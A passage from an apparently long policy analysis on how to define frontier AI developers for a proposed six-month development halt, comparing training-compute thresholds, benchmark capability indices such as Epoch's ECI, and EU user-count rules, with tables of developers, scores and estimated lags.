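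The ratio probably won't stay the same. Established developers release new models every few months, and OpenAI alone had eight in the table. If they release most of the new models, the number of companies could rise much more slowly than the number of models. If cheaper chips bring in newcomers, the club will grow much faster. Either way, a club with a fixed compute threshold has to keep admitting developers that are further and further behind the leaders.

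### Relative thresholds

The obvious fix is to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. The Centre for the Governance of AI considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Its median forecast is that the rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

In Epoch's table, xAI's Grok-3 is the largest training run, so the line would be at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Five developers have a model estimated above that line, namely xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. This looks much more like the usual idea of the frontier, and a club of five needs a discount factor of only 0.8. But Meta and Google qualify by a small margin. Meta qualifies through Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch made its estimate. Google qualifies through its 2023 model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, because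 Epoch's estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is only 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the newer Google models in the table have no estimate.

A rule that took the top ten developers by compute would be simpler still. It would drop Inflection and need a tiebreaker between Huawei and Aramco, which tie for tenth place. It would also include Nvidia, whose largest estimated run was about 4% the size of xAI's. The rule would always include ten developers, even if only five could plausibly build a record-breaking model.

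Relative rules also have a weakness, because one company's decision can change every other company's status. If a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the factor-of-ten threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. On the mid-2025 estimates, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google would all stop counting as frontier developers, even though they would be no less able to train a stronger model. The sample agreement could avoid this by fixing the threshold on the day the halt starts, as it does with the capability ceiling. Developers that later exceeded the threshold would be obvious candidates to join, but nobody could force them to.

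### What nobody can see, and what nobody agrees to count

Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch often has to estimate it. For some models, Epoch calculates it from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or from the chips and the training time. For others, it uses benchmark scores to estimate how much compute a model of that quality would normally have needed. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0 for the error.

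An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The method estimated Qwen-2.5 72B's training compute at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold, but the true figure is below that threshold. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true figure. A compute rule that relies on test scores is also somewhat circular, since a developer with an unusually efficient model appears to have used more compute than it did.

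Uncertainty in the estimates is a bigger problem at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because only two developers above it have a numerical estimate. Epoch calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP in its reasoning. The threshold falls in the middle of that range, so whether Anthropic qualified in mid-2025 depended on a guess about one model.

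Even with perfect records, a developer would need to know which stages of training to count. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Smaller stages then shape the model's behaviour, including reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend counting only pretraining. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance concerns pretraining, that later stages usually add only about 1% more compute, and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times.

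The case for counting only pretraining compute has weakened. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports estimates that later stages take 10% to 20% of all training compute, and many observers expect the share to rise. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and later stages make up 20% of the total. The total is then about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 threshold in California's law. A rule with the same threshold that counted only pretraining would not cover this developer. Under the AI Act's recitals, the total also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data.

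No version of the rule counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, "thinks" before it replies and does better on many tasks when it has longer to do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. A group of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large one. Under the sample agreement, a member could therefore get better results from an existing model during the halt without a large training run.

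### Ways to stay under the line

Some developers would fall below the threshold by accident and others on purpose. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes several ways to make it look as if a model took less compute to train than it did.

The first is to move work into a different model. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but the figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from. New York's abandoned distillation clause addressed the related case of a developer making a cheap model from an expensive one.

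Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum would also let a developer exclude discarded versions of a model from its compute total. If a developer trained five versions with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and kept the best, it could report only 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. Casper and colleagues would count all five versions, for a total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Developers could also use open models to get around a compute threshold. Casper and colleagues would normally exempt anything a developer downloads for free, because the compute used to make it is often impossible to trace and everyone else can use it too. But a developer could publish its own partly trained model, then download it and claim the exemption. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months, and treating companies that formally work together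 as one developer.

California's wording seems to leave a similar gap, because it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. If a company took another developer's open model, trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and added 2 × 10^25 of its own, it would have a model trained with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP but would apparently stay outside the definition.

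Casper and colleagues propose itemised, auditable accounts and separate triggers for cost and compute, so that evading one trigger doesn't help a company evade the other. These measures would close most of the gaps for companies that have agreed to be audited, but they do little about companies that haven't, which can keep their accounts however they choose.

An outsider may also be able to reach the ceiling without any tricks, because better training methods steadily reduce the compute that a given level of performance requires. Epoch cites estimates of a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement per year, which is roughly 1.3-fold to 2.3-fold over six months. If today's best model had taken 10^26 FLOP, a developer could match it at the end of the six-month halt with between 4.3 × 10^25 and 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and still be below the threshold that decides who has to stop.

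### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler know most of these objections and still consider training compute the best available measure for deciding which models regulators should examine. A developer that uses less compute to avoid a rule usually also reduces the capability the rule was meant to catch. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because they can't afford enough compute to reach it.

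The best argument for using training compute is probably that a developer can estimate it in advance. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* notes that many alternatives, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release, when a halt on building has already failed. California's definition includes developers that have only started a large training run, which gives the early warning a halt needs.

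But Heim and Koessler want compute to act as an initial filter that triggers notification and testing, which is much milder than a halt, and they want the test results to decide a developer's other obligations. They say that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a regulator finally requires. If the filter catches Aramco by mistake, the result is some unnecessary paperwork, and other rules can still apply to a dangerous model that the filter misses. But if the same filter is used to decide which companies join a halt, leaving out one strong developer can defeat the halt.

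Compute might be more useful for monitoring members than for choosing them. Competitors can't easily tell how strong an unfinished model is, but they can more easily verify that nobody is running a huge training job. Members could promise not to start any run above a certain size for six months and let their computing suppliers confirm that they haven't. Members would then discover cheating sooner, which matters a great deal in the models of cooperation described earlier.

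Google, Meta and xAI run their own data centres, so they would be their own compute suppliers, and the club would need independent inspectors. Transformer considers it unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions on a model and lie to the government about it. A private club has no power to fine anybody, so it can't count on members being as afraid to lie to it. A limit on large training runs also would not restrict gains from reinforcement learning on existing models or from longer thinking time.

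### Counting research spending instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would assess companies rather than models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten companies are at the American frontier.

A spending rule avoids many of the puzzles above because it treats spending on pretraining, reinforcement learning, failed experiments and synthetic data alike, and doesn't require deciding where one model ends and the next begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of big spenders to change more slowly than the models do, so lawmakers wouldn't have to keep revising the threshold. A well-funded newcomer would qualify based on its planned spending, before it had finished a model.

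They don't publish a list of names, but some changes to the group of 12 are fairly easy to guess. Microsoft and Amazon would probably join because of their enormous budgets, and so would Alibaba if the rule applied outside the United States. Inflection would almost certainly drop out, and Mistral and Zhipu might too. Aramco's place would depend on what the rule measures. It easily passes a test of total revenue like California's, but it would probably fail one based only on AI spending or, as in Anthropic's proposal, AI revenue.

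DeepSeek and Moonshot are hard to classify. Both are private, and their research budgets are difficult to establish from outside. If they achieve strong results cheaply, a spending rule will exclude them for the same reason that a compute rule does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its research among several legal entities to keep each below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that such a split would be conspicuous with so few companies at the frontier. They are more troubled by the second objection, that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers well behind the leaders. They concede that entity-based rules might not be enough in that case, although they would still want them for the leading companies. A halt would face this second problem much sooner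 than a regulator would, because an outsider only has to reach the members' level to end the halt.

Anthropic's proposal combines the approaches by requiring a developer to pass the compute test and one of the two financial tests. This would probably remove Inflection and Aramco from the list. But an extra condition can only remove developers, so it can't add DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot if they are below the compute line.

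### Count and verdict

If the 12 developers in Epoch's table signed the sample agreement, those at the bottom, such as Aramco and Inflection, would give up almost nothing because they would be unlikely to reach the ceiling within six months anyway. Including them would mean more signatures and meetings but little additional restraint. The agreement would mainly constrain the four or five developers at the top, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot remained free to continue. The standstill can last no longer than the closest non-signatory's lag, and training compute is a poor guide to that lag because a more efficient developer can be close behind with much less compute.

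Raising the training compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP makes the group easier to hold together but much less useful. Based on the available estimates, xAI and Anthropic would stop while OpenAI and Google continued.

This definition covers any developer that has trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP. In data ending in mid-2025, 12 developers qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Aramco. The number has almost certainly risen since. An agreement among only these developers could not be relied on to sustain a six-month halt, mainly because it would leave out capable developers that use less compute.

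## Defining frontier developers by benchmark capability

A rule based on test results would cover efficient developers that a compute threshold misses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's index of AI capability, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.0. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, though it calls this figure speculative. It estimates that DeepSeek's model took 9.7 × 10^24, which is about a seventh as much and just below the European compute threshold.

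Somebody has to choose the tests and the pass mark, and small changes to either can change the list of companies.

### Three rules

The Frontier Model Forum's definition covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer can show this with ordinary benchmarks or with assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately made the definition wider than the current state of the art to bring in more companies that could contribute to its work.

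Under its membership criteria, the Frontier Model Forum expects a company to have a strong model, acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release. Members must also support safety research and commit to at least three years of funding. The safety and funding conditions are reasonable for a safety organisation, but they would exclude a strong developer that doesn't care about safety, which is the company it is most important to include in a halt. Only the capability condition is therefore useful for deciding which companies belong in the club.

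Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers. The body would choose benchmarks, set thresholds on them and update both as models improved. Any organisation with a model above the thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether its models were open or closed. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Frontier Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, passing the review would become a condition of selling in the United States. The slowdown that Hassabis mentions would apply to the same companies.

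A US executive order of 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities, and that developers will receive their results only "as appropriate" and have little room to challenge them.

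Competitors could hardly use this test to decide which companies have to stop, because they can't see the threshold. The test also measures only one kind of ability, so a model excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might not be covered. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, points out that foreign developers may face objections at home if they hand their models to an American intelligence agency. The order does suit a halt on building in one way, because developers can ask for a decision on a model still in development.

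### How the two indices work

The Forum doesn't say how to combine benchmarks, so applying its rule requires a single ranking of general-purpose models. Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis each publish one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses test results to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Epoch AI launched it with nearly 40 benchmarks. A model earns a high score by doing well on difficult tests, and a test counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Epoch can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they did take.

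The expected result on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how steeply results improve with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and a k of 0.3. A model at 150 would get 18% and a model at 160 would get 82%, so the benchmark separates them easily. Models at 170 and 175 would get 98.9% and 99.8%, and a few badly written questions could hide the difference.

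The numbers on Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary because it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two. But the scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on it. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A planner can use that rate to convert a gap in points into a rough number of months.

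Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a simpler method. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, launched on 27 October 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. One of the coding tests measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's change.

### Eight developers pass the Forum's test

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had the highest ECI score (153.06 points) of any model that had been out for at least 12 months on 5 December 2026. In Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026, eight developers had models that scored higher. The table also shows the next two developers and converts each gap into time at 14 points a year.

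| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind the leader | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 5.15 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.12 | 5.36 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 | 6.06 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 6.33 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.18 | 7.30 | 6.3 |
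| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 | 7.32 | 6.3 |
| Zhipu (below the line) | GLM-5.2 | 152.02 | 10.46 | 9.0 |
| Thinking Machines (below the line) | Inkling-Small | 150.17 | 12.31 | 10.6 |

Five of the eight companies are American, and all five were also on the compute list. The other three, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese and were not on that list. Nvidia and Mistral, which the compute rule included, score about 143 points each, far below the cutoff.

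OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which has 155.07 points, on 11 December 2025. This will raise the baseline six days after the release, making the rule two points stricter. All eight developers would still pass on the September scores, but DeepSeek would pass by only 0.11 points and Meta by only 0.09.

Eight is probably an undercount, because developers have released stronger models since September and some companies lack data. Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks before it scores a model, and its September table has no model from ByteDance and nothing from Amazon since 2024. Either company might be above the threshold. A developer that wanted to stay off the list could do so by making its models hard to test.

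Artificial Analysis's index gives a slightly longer list. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.2 Codex (Xhigh)* estimates a score of 29 for GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI coding model also released on 11 December 2025. That model came out six days too late to be the baseline on 5 December, but the slightly older candidates were about as strong as OpenAI's models of that month. The Decoder reported scores of 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro on the version of the index then in use.

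In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic and OpenAI 53 points, Meta 48, Moonshot and Zhipu 42 or more each, Alibaba 40 and DeepSeek 36. Google had a model at 50 by late October. According to the model directory LLMBase, xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's tests in July, when GPT-5.2's score had fallen to 42. At least nine developers therefore pass: the eight from the ECI, plus Zhipu, whose newer GLM-5.3 isn't in Epoch's September table.

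### Within five points of the leader

A stricter rule would include only developers within five points of the leader on the ECI. On the September scores, the cutoff would be 157.48, and only Anthropic and OpenAI are above it. Moonshot falls short by 0.15 points and Google by 0.36.

At 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months. Release dates give similar lags. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 4.4 months after OpenAI first passed K3's score with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. The same comparison gives 5.3 months for Google, 4.9 for Alibaba, about six for Meta and a little over six for xAI and DeepSeek. All of these are within a month of the table's figures, so the lags look fairly reliable as measures of public models.

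Benchmark gaps are less reliable as forecasts. Moonshot's best score rose almost 17 points in the year to July 2026, faster than the frontier as a whole, and at that pace Moonshot would need 3.7 months to draw level. Meta gained 19.5 points between Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and Muse Spark a year later, so a developer that looks a year behind may not stay that far behind. Thinking Machines, a newer American company, had no model on the index before July 2026.

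Five points represents less time on Artificial Analysis's scale. Its top model in November, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. If models of December 2025 would score about 29 on the same tests, the top score rose by 36 points in 11 months. At that rate, five points is only about six weeks of progress, and four months would be about 14 points. These figures are rough because the 29 is an estimate and may come from an earlier version of the index.

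Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed within five points of the top of this index since July, but the third-place company keeps changing. Moonshot was third in July, when its Kimi K3 scored 57, at most three points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Meta was third in September, with 48 points to the leader's 53. Google was third by mid-November, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Each was close enough to the leader to qualify at the time, but a list of the top three companies made in July would have been out of date by September.

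The top position is even less permanent. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. Of the 13 record-setting models in Epoch's data from September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one.

### How much the scores can move

Every ECI score has a margin of error, which affects the strict rule more than the Forum's. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for most models, such as 154.74 to 159.70 for Kimi K3. The strict line of 157.48 falls inside the intervals for Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI and Meta, so the data can't firmly exclude any of those five. If the Forum's baseline of 153.06 is treated as exact, the intervals for all eight developers lie entirely above it, and only Zhipu's crosses it.

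The baseline isn't exact, and Epoch recalculates every score whenever it adds models or results. In an earlier table from Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro ranked first, 0.29 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. By September, Claude Fable 5 was ahead by 0.77. Meta's original Muse Spark fell from 154.57 points in the earlier table to 152.56 in the later one, which moved it from above Gemini 3 Pro to below it, although neither model had changed. In November, Epoch switched to a new statistical method that lets it compare pairs of models directly, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index later that month, so the same two developers still led.

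Artificial Analysis's scores change more sharply because the company replaces its tests. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when it came out in June 2026 and 50 in September, after several revisions to the index. In August, Artificial Analysis also changed the AI model that grades some of the answers, which moved most scores by less than a point but raised Muse Spark 1.2's by 2.7. The machine-learning writer Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

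An agreement that used either index would therefore need to specify the version and date. It would be simpler for the companies to calculate the list once and write the names into the agreement.

### Fixed scores and moving ones

A standards body could also set a fixed passing score. In July 2026, six developers had a model above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, up from two in early June. The ECI data cover a longer period. The table applies three rules on two dates, using the models available on each date and Epoch's September scores.

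| Rule | Developers on 1 January 2026 | Developers on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score of 150 | 2 | 10 |
| Within five points of the leader | 2 | 2 |
| Better than every model deployed for 12 months | 8 | 10 |

A fixed score keeps admitting weaker developers, just as a fixed compute threshold does. The five-point rule keeps the club small but changes its membership. In January, the two developers were OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic missed the line by a tenth of a point. By September, Anthropic was in and Google was out. The Forum's rule gives a larger club, with eight to ten members, that seems to grow slowly if at all. (It admitted ten on 1 September because the baseline on that day was still GPT-5. With Gemini 3 Pro as the baseline, the same scores give eight.)

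Fixed capability thresholds make more sense when they mark a danger. Many companies' internal safety rules use such thresholds, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Its example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. That model would be just as dangerous if five other developers already had one. A halt meant to prevent one specific capability should therefore use a fixed threshold. The sample agreement needs a relative rule because it caps general ability at today's best.

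A halt would also interfere with the Forum's rule, because the baseline would keep rising while the best models stopped improving. If the halt began in December 2026, the baseline by mid-June 2027 would be Claude Fable 5, at 162.48 points instead of 153.06. On the September scores, the six members behind Anthropic and OpenAI would have to gain roughly five to seven points to remain frontier developers. After a 12-month halt, the leading model would have been in wide deployment for a year and only its developer would still qualify, so the group would have to fix its membership on the first day of the halt.

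"Widely deployed" also needs a definition. A week after Claude Fable 5 came out, Artificial Analysis noted that nobody could use it. It is unclear whether an interruption like that restarts the 12 months. The answer could move the baseline by nearly a point, more than the margin by which DeepSeek and Meta are about to pass.

### Choosing the tests

A developer that leads on one benchmark can be well behind on another. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the two models tied for first place overall in September, but Astra scored 59% on a test of command-line work and Fable scored 52%. On a test of automating business processes, Astra scored 69%, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 67%, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 62%. A strict rule based on that test would have admitted xAI, which is sixth on the ECI.

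Evaluators also disagree about which model is strongest. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and biology, while Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first. This disagreement matters little for a club that includes both developers, but it would matter if the halt's ceiling depended on which model was stronger.

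A model's ranking also depends on how much computing it may use on each question. Artificial Analysis tests Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, where an average task takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54. In September, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task, so a test with a tight budget would have favoured OpenAI. A benchmark rule does count the gains from longer thinking, which a rule based on training compute leaves out.

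Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning that the best models score so highly that the results no longer separate them. GPT-5.2 scored 99% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and Artificial Analysis dropped that test and two others from its index soon afterwards. The top score on the revised index was 50, compared with 73 on the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. If the NSA's classified test were no harder than ExploitBench, it could show that a model was dangerous, but not which of two such models was stronger.

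Hassabis expects benchmarks to saturate and would have his standards body replace them, but each replacement is a chance to argue about who should qualify. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". They want the body to admit that confidence in its early evaluations is provisional. They also want people who receive no money from AI companies to write the specifications, whereas Hassabis would at first develop the evaluations in consultation with the Frontier Labs. Every company consulted would know which benchmarks put it above the line, and the possibility of a halt would give it a reason to influence the choice.

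### Training to the test and underperforming on it

A developer can raise its model's score by training it on problems that closely resemble the test, without making the model much more useful. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could inflate some scores, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. The main defence is to keep the test questions private. Private or held-out tests now make up 60% of Artificial Analysis's index, and Hassabis wants his standards body to build tests that no developer has seen.

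When Artificial Analysis introduced the new version, the gap between the best model overall and the best from the open-weight developers grew from three points to 12. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among the open-weight developers' models, at 46. This fits the theory that public tests had overstated the abilities of those developers' models, but doesn't prove it, because the new version also tests different skills. If the theory is right, Moonshot is further behind than its ECI score indicates, and a halt by the leaders alone would last longer than four months.

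A developer can lower its benchmark score more easily than it can inflate it, and can do so without lying. Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but adds safeguards that can pass sensitive questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that this happened in about 8% of its tasks, mostly scientific questions. Anthropic presents these safeguards as protection against misuse, and Claude Fable 5 still took first place. But a developer just above a threshold could add similar safeguards, or offer only a faster and cheaper setting, and its published score would fall below the threshold with no change to the underlying model.

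Keeping the test questions private doesn't prevent this, because a developer can lower its model's score without seeing them. Inspectors would have to test the underlying model with its safeguards off. Nguyen and colleagues point out that evaluators today get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. They propose covering access to internal, unreleased systems in the same agreement as the companies' funding, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

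Unreleased models also affect the lags. Both indices mostly rank models that customers can use, while the sample agreement sets its ceiling by the best model in existence. If Anthropic has a much stronger model in-house, the ceiling is higher than in Epoch's table, and Moonshot needs longer than 4.4 months to reach it. But Moonshot may have an unreleased model too. A benchmark rule also can't give early warning as a compute rule can, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

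### Prestige and duties

Hassabis says the title of Frontier Lab would carry "significant prestige". A company that wants investors, customers and good researchers would probably want the title. At first, Frontier Labs would only be encouraged to publish technical details, vet key staff and fund safety research. On those terms, most developers near the benchmark threshold would try to exceed it, and the main risk would be that some trained their models specifically to score well on the benchmarks.

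Heavier duties reverse the incentive to score well. Wilson Sonsini considers a model the government labels "covered" a strong candidate for export controls, and Ropes & Gray warns that giving officials early access could expose trade secrets. A developer that expected to lose foreign sales because of the label would rather score slightly lower. Prestige also matters less abroad. Nguyen and colleagues expect even American allies to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek would have even less reason to value its approval.

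A halt is the heaviest duty, but it falls mainly on the leaders, since the other members can keep improving up to the ceiling. At 14 points a year, a developer gains seven points in six months. Meta and DeepSeek, a little more than seven points behind, could work at their usual pace for the entire halt without reaching the ceiling. Moonshot would have to stop only for the last month and a half. These companies would get the title and a chance to catch up while giving up almost nothing, so even modest prestige might persuade them.

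Anthropic and OpenAI would lose nearly all of their four-to-six-month lead over the other six companies by the end of the halt. No title could make up for that, since both already have the reputation it would give them. They would need another reason to sign, such as fear of what the next models could do.

### Counts and verdicts

The strict rule covers any developer whose best model is within five ECI points of the leader. In data from 1 September 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI qualify. Two companies can watch each other closely, and in the pricing model described earlier they need a discount factor of only 0.5. But Moonshot would reach their level in about 4.4 months and Google in about 4.6. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI alone could probably hold back the frontier for about four months, so it fails the six-month test.

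The wide rule covers any developer whose best model beats every model that has been widely deployed for 12 months. With Gemini 3 Pro as the baseline and scores from 1 September 2026, eight developers qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Zhipu, the nearest outsider with a score, is about nine months behind, so at usual rates of progress the eight could sustain a six-month halt without an outsider undoing it. Zhipu's newer model has probably closed some of that gap, so inviting Zhipu as a ninth member would be safer. Eight equal members need a discount factor of about 0.88, which is demanding but not hopeless. The wide rule could work, but only if the three Chinese developers take part. Without them, the five American companies could sustain a halt of only about four months.

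## Defining frontier developers by number of users

A list based on user numbers would be easy to explain, because far more people have heard of ChatGPT than of any capability index. European law already classifies online services by number of users. But a halt depends on which companies could build a stronger model, whereas user numbers show how widely a model's effects spread.

### Two European rules

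The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly "active recipients" in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the Commission to adjust that number if the population grows or shrinks by 5% or more.

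On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It designated Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large platforms on the same day, bringing the total number of designated services to 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. It will have to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, users' mental well-being, elections and public security, among other things.

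ChatGPT is far from a borderline case. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier. That figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these people are only part of its European audience, because the chatbot often answers without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and it remains unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated separately.

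The AI Act has a different user test. Its Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold still poses systemic risk. One item is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold. The Commission can still decide that a model that meets the 10,000-user threshold poses no systemic risk, because the presumption covers only one item on the list.

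A threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU is low for a large developer. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models reached more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. If only 0.5% of those were registered users in the EU, OpenAI would meet the threshold.

### What counts as a user

Under the DSA, a search engine's users are the people who submit a query and see the results, whether or not they have an account. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) says that companies should avoid counting the same person twice where possible, but may not track people to do so. Companies may exclude bots they can identify. Annex XIII counts registered businesses instead, so a bank with 50,000 employees using ChatGPT counts once.

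Paying customers are a much smaller group than users. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but only a little over 100 million, or about one in 12, pay for it, according to the Chinese news site DoNews.

Users are hardest to count when they reach a model through a product built by another developer. These developers usually connect to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. If an airline builds a booking assistant on Claude, Anthropic may see only one API account for a million travellers. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests that every company offering a model to many people, including one that hosts another company's model, should report how many people used it each month. The airline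 would report its travellers, Anthropic would report the airline, and a regulator would add up the totals for each model. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible. The count would leave out people who download an open model and run it privately.

They reject surveys, partly because people rarely know which version of a model they are using. This is a problem for the AI Act, which regulates individual models, but much less of one for a club of companies, because respondents would only have to remember using Gemini, for example. A club could also use surveys to check what its members report.

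Some checking of user counts would be useful, because companies have reasons to report different numbers to different audiences. OpenAI uses its figure of 1.2 billion weekly users to attract advertisers. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI and academic researchers acknowledged in a 2025 study that their method could count the same person more than once. It identified signed-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookies, so someone who used a phone and a laptop without signing in would count as two people. Nobody has shown that OpenAI manipulated the figure, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

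### Five developers above 100 million users

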